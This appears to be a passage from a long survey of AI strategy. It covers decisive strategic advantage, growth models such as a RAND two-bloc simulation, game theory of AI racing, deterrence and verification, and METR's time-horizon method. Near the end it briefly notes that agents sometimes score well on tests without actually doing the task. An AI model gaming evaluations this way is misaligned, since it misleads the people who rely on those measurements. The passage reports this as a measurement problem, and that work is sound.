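A company's size is also an obstacle. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers of Bostrom's book considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

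### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of the future as a kind of Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast, but argued from military history that a single project could still gain a decisive advantage. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and Germany in 1939 would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore often have been enough for domination, although no country ever had one. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage.

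Kokotajlo thought that a company could build up such a lead without out-innovating everyone else combined. If each project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, makes the fastest progress, and adds to its secrets faster than its rivals. Leaks would erode this lead, but Kokotajlo expected them to increase much less than the pace of research, since people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that, given this kind of gradual acceleration, a single project would become able to take over the world.

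He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from published research, which both competitors can use, the lead in time shrinks.

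Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its follower gains 100 ideas a year, which gives the leader a one-year lead. Public progress then raises the follower's rate to 1,000 ideas a year, while the leader's secret ideas grow to 110. The leader is now further ahead in ideas but only about six weeks ahead in time. To keep its one-year lead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas, as many as a ten-year lead used to require.

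Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely developers share in the acceleration, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes. He still thought such an advantage was more likely than during the Industrial Revolution, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years would probably be doing enough to gain a decisive advantage. That would bring the case closer to the rows of the table where only the leader speeds up.

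According to Kokotajlo, Christiano accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones, so a company might take over a government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing faster than the others. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what happens if AI and robots can do all work, so that an economy can turn its output into more labour. Growth may then become super-exponential, with larger economies growing faster than smaller ones.

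In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 do not trade or learn from each other, the smaller reaches only 100 by the time the larger reaches 600, and the larger one's share of total output rises from 60% to 86%. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, their shares would not change.

Trade makes it harder for a country to pull away from the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

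Davidson regards diffusion as the strongest objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. AI can supply thinking, but factories, raw materials and manual workers are spread around the world. An American AI company would earn a great deal by advising a German manufacturer how to build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. To prevent such diffusion, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, at the risk of losing customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a coalition extending today's chip export controls is the most likely to make that effort.

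A single company could outgrow the rest of the world only under even more extreme conditions. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a rival catches up. It would have to double its physical capital every month to overtake the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reached human level, though he later came to think faster growth was more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

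### RAND's model of two competing economies

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) combines growth and diffusion in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political dominance.

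The model tracks four gaps between a leading and a following economy, or bloc. T is the gap in technology, meaning how productive each bloc's AI is. D is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI. H is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and energy. Y is the resulting gap in income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

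Apart from a temporary head start for the leader, the gaps change each year as follows (with simpler letters than Sytsma's):

change in T = a × T + b × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = c × T − d × D − q × (D − H), with the last term only when D is larger than H

change in H = m × Y − g × H

Better technology encourages wider use of AI, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. Both raise income, which pays for hardware. If a bloc wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows deployment, and the bloc learns only from the AI it can run. Y equals T + D when hardware is plentiful and investment responds at once. When hardware is scarce, H replaces D. Sytsma also simulates slow investment, in which factories and other ordinary capital adjust gradually, so income responds later.

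| Coefficient | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| a | Whether the technology gap fades through diffusion (negative) or feeds its own growth (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| b | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| c | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| d | How quickly the deployment gap fades | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| q | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
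| m | How strongly extra income raises hardware investment | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| g | How quickly the hardware gap fades | 0.10 to 0.37 |

If a is negative and hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only when the forces closing the two gaps, measured by |a| × d, are stronger than the feedback between them, measured by b × c. If the technology gap fades by 15% a year and the deployment gap by 20%, |a| × d is 0.03. When b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. When both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though each gap would fade without the other. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

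A lead can grow too slowly to matter for a long time. In the second case, the logarithmic gap eventually grows by only about 2.7% a year, so a bloc with 1.5 times the follower's income would need roughly 26 years to reach 2.25 times. If a is positive, by contrast, the lead grows in these equations whatever the other coefficients are.

### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each coefficient at random from its range. The leader received a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widened its lead in technology, deployment and hardware. Half the runs used fast investment and half used slow investment.

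In 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the two blocs were converging. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout to get that far ahead. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's entire output. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

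A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed, because in these equations the coefficients alone determine whether a lead eventually grows or fades. The size of the early lead affects how soon the gap becomes extreme.

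Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*. Sytsma labels this an intelligence explosion, which is broader than the usual meaning because it includes even very weak self-reinforcement. In a newsletter summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that these runs took a median of about 10 years to reach the gap, though some took only three. The other 82 runs took about 14.5 years.

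### Dominance through hardware investment

Those 82 runs are the main evidence that a lead could become decisive even if technology keeps spreading to the follower. Only two of them relied solely on the feedback loop between technology and deployment. In most cases, a hardware shortage eventually limits deployment, and further growth then depends on who can afford to build more hardware.

In the other 80 runs, the leader used its higher income to build data centres faster than the follower could. The extra hardware let it use more AI, and the experience of using it improved the leader's technology, which raised its income again. A hardware shortage slows both blocs, but the richer one can afford to overcome it sooner, so the shortage helps it stay ahead.

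With fast investment, this loop makes a lead grow if b × m exceeds (g − m) times the rate at which technology spreads. Suppose the technology gap fades by 10% a year and the hardware gap by 20%. If m is 0.05, which Sytsma roughly equates with spending an extra 5% of GDP on AI infrastructure, b has to exceed 0.3. If m is 0.01, b has to exceed 1.9, which is well outside the range Sytsma considers. The hardware route therefore depends on very high investment or slow diffusion. Sytsma based the lowest value of m on the world's current spending on cloud infrastructure, which is a few tenths of a percent of GDP, and the highest on a wartime mobilisation, at about 10% of GDP.

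When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many observers took it as evidence that American leads do not last. Sytsma replies in the newsletter that more efficient methods can close a gap in models without closing one in data centres or in the use of AI. If the hardware route matters most, a country could have models as good as its rival's and still fall further behind.

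### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chip supply and its ability to expand infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts b and m by a fifth, makes hardware shortages 40% more restrictive, lowers a by 0.04 and makes the hardware gap fade slightly faster.

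Medium denial averted the hundredfold gap in 6% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and in 68% of those without it. Making denial 50% stronger raised these figures to 12% and 93%. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader's AI spreads through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. At medium strength, it averted fewer than 1% of extreme outcomes in the self-reinforcing runs and about 15% in the others.

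Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The self-reinforcing runs support the claim that timing matters, since strong denial averted about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early, but only 12% if it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, force also mattered a great deal. Weak denial that began at a fivefold gap worked in 30% of cases, compared with 93% for strong denial, and strong denial was only slightly less effective if it began somewhat later.

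The policy does poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because the model assumes a small policy effect. Lowering a by 0.04 makes it negative only if it started below 0.04, and the simulations include values up to 0.50. Nobody has measured how much real restrictions would change a. It is also unclear whether a follower could impose them. In the model, the follower restricts the leader's supply, but in practice the United States, which most observers regard as the leader, restricts China's access to advanced chips.

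### How much the assumptions determine the results

The simulated shares depend on the range chosen for a, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and about 62.5% of runs therefore had a positive value. A positive value means that technology is self-reinforcing, which guarantees a growing lead in the equations. These runs account for most of the roughly 80% that did not converge.

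The hundredfold results depend just as heavily on this choice. About 78% of the runs where a was positive reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If only one run in five had assumed self-reinforcement, with everything else unchanged, about 20% of all runs would have reached that gap, instead of 51%. In the simulations, a lead can become extreme under many combinations of assumptions, but the results don't measure how likely those combinations are.

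Historical evidence puts r, the returns to research effort, close to 1, which gives little reason to expect a strongly positive a. If r were exactly 1, two fully automated developers on the same path would both grow at a constant rate, and the ratio between their technologies would stay the same. That corresponds to an a of about zero without diffusion and below zero with it. The middle of Sytsma's range for a is 0.10. The comparison is rough because T covers technology across the whole economy, while r covers only AI software.

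The upper limit of 0.50 has a weaker basis than the rest of the range. Sytsma used an estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and chose a value of four. He then assumed that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives diffusion. On these assumptions, the logarithmic technology gap grows by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies 0.5 by the gap, so it matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The gap grows 2.3 times as fast in the model as the estimate implies when the lead is tenfold, and more slowly than the estimate implies when the lead is small.

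The coefficients also stay the same however far apart the two blocs are. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and stronger reasons to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, many of the runs in which the gap grows without limit would instead level off at a very large gap. Gan's model has a milder form of this effect, in which copying alone eventually stops the gap from widening if the leader's speed is constant.

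The model also makes it easier for the leader to turn better AI into income by treating AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that each additional AI worker is as useful as the last. If people remain necessary for some tasks, extra AI adds less, and a lead in deployment takes longer to become a lead in income. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that this would change the timing and size of the gap but not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. The leader may also not keep all the income, because, as in Davidson's example of the German factory, if AI needs machines and workers in other countries, some of the income it generates will go abroad.

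The model also assumes that AI is reliable and stays under its operators' control. If a bloc cannot trust its most capable systems, better technology does not lead to wider use, and the feedback through deployment and hardware weakens. If the bloc uses them anyway and loses control, it could lead in measured income without anyone there controlling that income. Sytsma therefore presents the results as conditional on solving these problems. Sytsma leaves open whether trying to get ahead makes them harder to solve, which game-theoretic models of racing address.

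The United States and China may each be ahead in some respects, but the simulations never give the follower a head start in any of the three areas modelled. Anthropic says the United States and its allies hold a substantial lead in computing power, while the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. In Sytsma's equations, a Chinese lead in deployment would improve Chinese technology through experience, while an American lead in hardware would limit how far China could expand its use of AI. The two-bloc model also leaves out alliances and other countries, which could supply either side with chips, customers or technology.

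## Game theory of racing, restraint and deterrence

In the economic models, both sides develop AI as fast as they can. Game theorists treat speed as a choice, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Their models also allow for a disaster that would harm everyone, including the winner, and rushing makes that disaster more likely.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

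A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" e runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at:

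s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With µ at 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
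| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk in this model. A higher µ lowers it, because teams then differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. However, if µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

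Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.8 and 70% with a lead of 0.3.

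In this model, the teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same main result about the number of competitors using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them.

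### A two-developer example

A smaller game shows when racing stops being the best reply, meaning the choice that has the highest payoff given what the other side does. Developers A and B each choose to race or pause. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 10, losing −10, and a disaster −90 for each developer. If both pause, each gets 0. The game's structure comes from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, but the numbers are invented.

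| Choices | A's expected payoff at 5% disaster risk | A's expected payoff at 20% disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B pauses | 5 | −10 |
| A pauses, B races | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get −4.5, although each would prefer that both pause. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a 20% risk, A should still race if B races, but should pause if B pauses. This is a Stag Hunt, in which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

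The game changes at the risk of disaster where racing alone has an expected value of zero. This threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the disaster, here 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to bring a vastly longer life may value winning far more. That would raise the threshold, to 50% if winning were as good as a disaster is bad.

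The harm from losing does not affect the threshold, but the greater it is, the more confident A must be that B will also pause. At a 20% risk, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, that minimum would be 71%.

Once B has decided to race, the size of the disaster also makes no difference to A's choice, because A faces the same 20% risk either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on a similar point, that a shared catastrophe may not deter racing, however large it is, when coming second is costly. This no longer holds if A's racing adds enough risk. If the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40% when both race, racing against B is worth −36 to A and pausing is worth −26, so A should pause even if B doesn't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competition makes the winner less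 careful.

### How automation changes the payoffs

If AI agents turn a small lead into a large one, winning becomes more valuable. If its value rises from 10 to 30, the risk threshold rises from 10% to 25%. At a 20% risk, racing alone is then worth 6 instead of −10, so the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

States may gain less from winning the AI race than it appears. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could realistically test a plan to destroy all of an opponent's weapons at once, and the opponent could use decoys or other delivery methods. Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups build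 weapons of mass destruction, which one country's lead in AGI would do little to prevent.

A rival's ability to catch up affects the incentive to race as much as the size of the prize does. At a 5% risk, A gains 5 by racing while B pauses. If B can resume work when it notices A racing, and still has a 30% chance of winning, A loses 0.7 instead and mutual pausing is stable. Automation could make catching up harder by compounding the leader's head start, or easier by letting the follower rent or steal the leader's agents.

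*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these factors in a model of two states that want superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and pausing carries none. When the states are nearly level, both race if they fear disaster too little. If they fear it more, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable outcomes, and if they fear it still more, each pauses whatever the other does. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

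In the model, states have a selfish reason to pause. However, the paper says that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but should grow as the perceived harm from losing control rises. The 15% figure, which is based on expert surveys, is very uncertain, and governments will act on their own estimates.

### Whether rivals can see each other's choices

Knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but seeing what a rival is doing can make a race safer if developers can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further development is risky, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of technology. At that level, a firm still developing alone would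 no longer find the extra profit worth the risk, so its rival can stop first without being left behind.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival's research continues to endanger both. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects the other is the kind that never stops. Faster detection does not always help. When trust is moderate, it can lead each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only if detection is faster still.

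A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a share of the fastest possible pace of AI development. Disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Firms can race or "pace", which means developing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

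Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls as its rival improves, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Suppose the firms start with equal capability and safety is level with it. They can sustain pacing if the effective hazard, a measure of how quickly racing exposes them to disaster, is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds (1 − g) × α. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half speed, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up less growth by pacing.

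This result assumes that the firms see each other's progress immediately. In practice, a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. If rivals learn about a model only on release, after a delay L, a cheating firm can build up a lead of (1 − g) × L before they react. If the delay is six months and developing safely halves a firm's speed (g = 0.5), the lead is three months of full-speed development. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

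Knowing who is ahead and knowing who is keeping to a limit therefore call for different policies. Publishing exactly how far ahead each developer is may increase the pressure on those who are nearly level, while confirming that a developer is keeping to a limit gives its rivals a reason to keep to it too. An inspector may be unable to confirm this without revealing something about how far ahead the developer is.

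### Racing to secure a lead

The best strategy depends on several facts that nobody has established. These include whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage, whether rivals can agree to hold back, and whether a state can suppress another's AI programme, according to a RAND paper that Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*. RAND recommends that the United States invest in keeping its options open. The case for racing assumes that a lead is valuable and that rivals will not hold back.

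If a rival is going to race anyway, pausing gives up a chance to win and may do little to prevent a disaster. In the two-developer example, racing is the better reply to a rival that races, at both levels of risk. The American Enterprise Institute, as quoted by Roussel and colleagues, used this reasoning to argue that a moratorium in the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. It cited Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

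*Against racing to AGI* objects that this reasoning treats the rival's decision as fixed. A country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, and rushing leaves everyone less time to test systems and adapt to them. In the example, provoking a race at a 20% risk lowers the developer's payoff from 0 to −18.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but added to their own risk of a setback. In data from 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage it, though the effect of race position was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

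These findings came from an exploratory analysis, after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. For example, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe. Participants were also playing for themselves, and each bore only their own risk. The experiment makes it plausible that one competitor's racing provokes others to race, but it gives little idea of how strongly a government or a company would react.

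Supporters of racing can reply that China and its companies have their own reasons to build advanced AI. If so, American restraint would have little influence on them. The argument for racing is therefore convincing against a rival firmly committed to building it, but much weaker as a reason to start a race or speed one up.

### Gaining a lead and spending it on safety

A developer that is far ahead can slow down and still stay ahead. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the lead doubles the winner's safety level, up to complete safety. A careful developer might therefore race now, build a lead, and use it for testing and safety research when its models become dangerous. At the rate of diffusion in Gan's model, a leader six months ahead could stop for about a year before the follower caught up. Agents might also get more safety research done in that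 year than people could.

The main difficulty is that the leader has to race first. Its rivals may speed up in response, so that everyone reaches dangerous capabilities sooner and the lead is no larger than before. The leader may also refuse to pause later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader whose AI is far ahead of safety research never pauses, because its existing models would remain dangerous while it waited and it would also lose profits and its position.

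If safety work is closer behind, the same leader does stop. It lets the follower catch up because it expects both of them to hold back from then on. That gives supporters of this strategy a partial reply, since a lead can provide time for safety work if the follower is also willing to hold back once it has caught up. If the follower would race past instead, the leader has to restart before its lead is gone, and the pause may be too short. A promise to use a lead for safety work would be easier to believe if the developer said in advance what would make it stop and let outsiders check.

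### Agreeing on limits that others can verify

When the risk of disaster is high enough to make the race a Stag Hunt, each side prefers to keep an agreement to pause as long as the other does. Each side needs confidence that the other is complying, but the agreement does not strictly need punishments. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement also has to deter cheating, for example through the threat that everybody will resume racing.

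Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can provide this confidence. Inspectors could count missiles without learning much else about a country. But civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same machines, so inspectors of AI would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. A state might then reject inspections even if it intended to keep the agreement.

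One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to be recognisably different from civilian ones, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. The requirement could help with weapons, but a research agent that improves the next commercial model is a civilian system, and labelling military AI would not reveal how fast that agent is working.

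Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and ways to pause particular research workloads. They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside companies, as the United States already does in the nuclear and banking industries. Such a supervisor would see what the agents are doing much more easily than a foreign intelligence service could. It would be harder to convince a rival government that the findings are true without revealing the company's methods.

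### Research by agents inside data centres

Research by agents is likely to be harder for outsiders to track than research by people. A large human research effort requires recruitment, and rivals may notice when well-known scientists change jobs or stop publishing. But a company can expand an automated workforce by giving agents more of the chips it already has. A data centre could serve customers during the day and run research agents at night, and its electricity use might not reveal the difference.

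Chan and colleagues warn that developers could automate a great deal without anyone outside the company seeing it, because they use their most capable systems internally first. Existing reporting rules either do not properly cover this use or do not specify which measurements a company must provide. Software improvements need no new buildings that a satellite could photograph, and they can spread through a company's computers as soon as its staff approve them.

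Faster research also makes delays in detection more serious, because a developer gets further in the same number of months. Inspections every few months might be enough for human research but far too infrequent for automated research. However, chips are physical objects, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Verification is therefore more promising for limits on how much computing power a developer uses than for limits on what its agents discover.

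### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A state that cannot reach an agreement might threaten to stop its rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe such a strategy, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, which could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The aim is to make a bid for dominance pointless, so that neither side attempts it.

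In the two-developer example, A gains 5 by racing alone at a 5% risk. If successful sabotage would leave A with −5, the threat deters A once B has more than a 50% chance of detecting and successfully sabotaging A's effort. B must also be willing to act. B loses 14 if A races alone, so B would accept a 10% chance of a war worth −100 to prevent it, but not a 20% chance.

Deterrence fails if B cannot tell whether A is racing. Suppose B stops a real race 70% of the time, but also attacks by mistake 40% of the time when A has paused. A then loses 2 on average whether it races or pauses, so it has no reason to pause. Hidden research by agents makes both errors more likely. B might miss a dangerous project, or attack a data centre that was only serving customers.

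Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection examines how a state could avert such attacks. The state could protect and hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being more open or sharing technology. Hiding facilities conflicts with openness, since a hidden data centre is harder to attack but also harder to inspect. Retaliation is difficult when cyberattacks or covert sabotage leave the victim unsure who was responsible. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, the fear that a rival was about to gain that ability could provoke an attack.

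Defenders of deterrence can answer that the danger of preventive attack exists whether or not any country adopts it as a policy. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. Announcing a clear limit early would give the rival a chance to stay below it. But both sides must be able to observe what is being limited, such as the size of a data centre, so deterrence needs much of the same monitoring as an agreement. Deterrence can punish cheating where an agreement has no other enforcement, but it is a poor substitute for verification.

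### Whether faster development could increase stability

Most of these arguments treat speed as a danger, but Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the collection, argues that a faster race could make war less likely. Kreps sees the most danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or intend. The argument draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to others, who then arm themselves. Similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. In Kreps's view, getting through the uncertain period quickly would leave states less time to misjudge each other.

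Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how an opponent might respond to sanctions or a blockade, and to spot risks in their own plans. If rivals used similar simulations, they might agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they disagreed about whether to make it.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in the next chapter. Competition had already shortened safety testing by 2025. In 2023, companies sometimes held back finished models for many months, but two years later they typically reported external testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods may explain part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage expects cutting corners to have more serious consequences as AI becomes more capable and armed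 forces adopt it.

Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to observe one another's progress, at least through published test results and signs of how much computing power they use. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that keeps it secret, and suggests introducing transparency in small, verifiable steps. Chip tracking and hardware audits could provide some of that transparency. Yet a race gives developers a reason to hide their work, and automated research makes hiding it easier. Without transparency, faster development would shorten the uncertain period but make each month of it more dangerous, because a rival's capabilities could change more between observations.

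Kreps's argument also depends on the timetable. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty and a large benefit from shortening it. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is closer to the truth, the period of uncertainty is already short, and further acceleration would mostly reduce the time available to set up the monitoring on which Kreps's argument relies.

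## Controlled tests of agents on research and software tasks

The growth models and the racing games both depend on how much agents can contribute to AI research. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a set task under known conditions and comparing its result with that of a person or an earlier model. This separates the agent's ability from everything else that changes inside a company at the same time, such as new staff and more chips. But a test covers only the tasks its designers included, and most of those have answers that a computer can check.

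### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known result of such tests is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR first times people on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task.

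The shortest tasks, such as recalling a point of programming syntax, take seconds. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task that took people about eight hours. They had to speed up a tool for testing trades by writing code for graphics chips, while keeping all its functions.

An agent then attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs, because agents sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can be written as:

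chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

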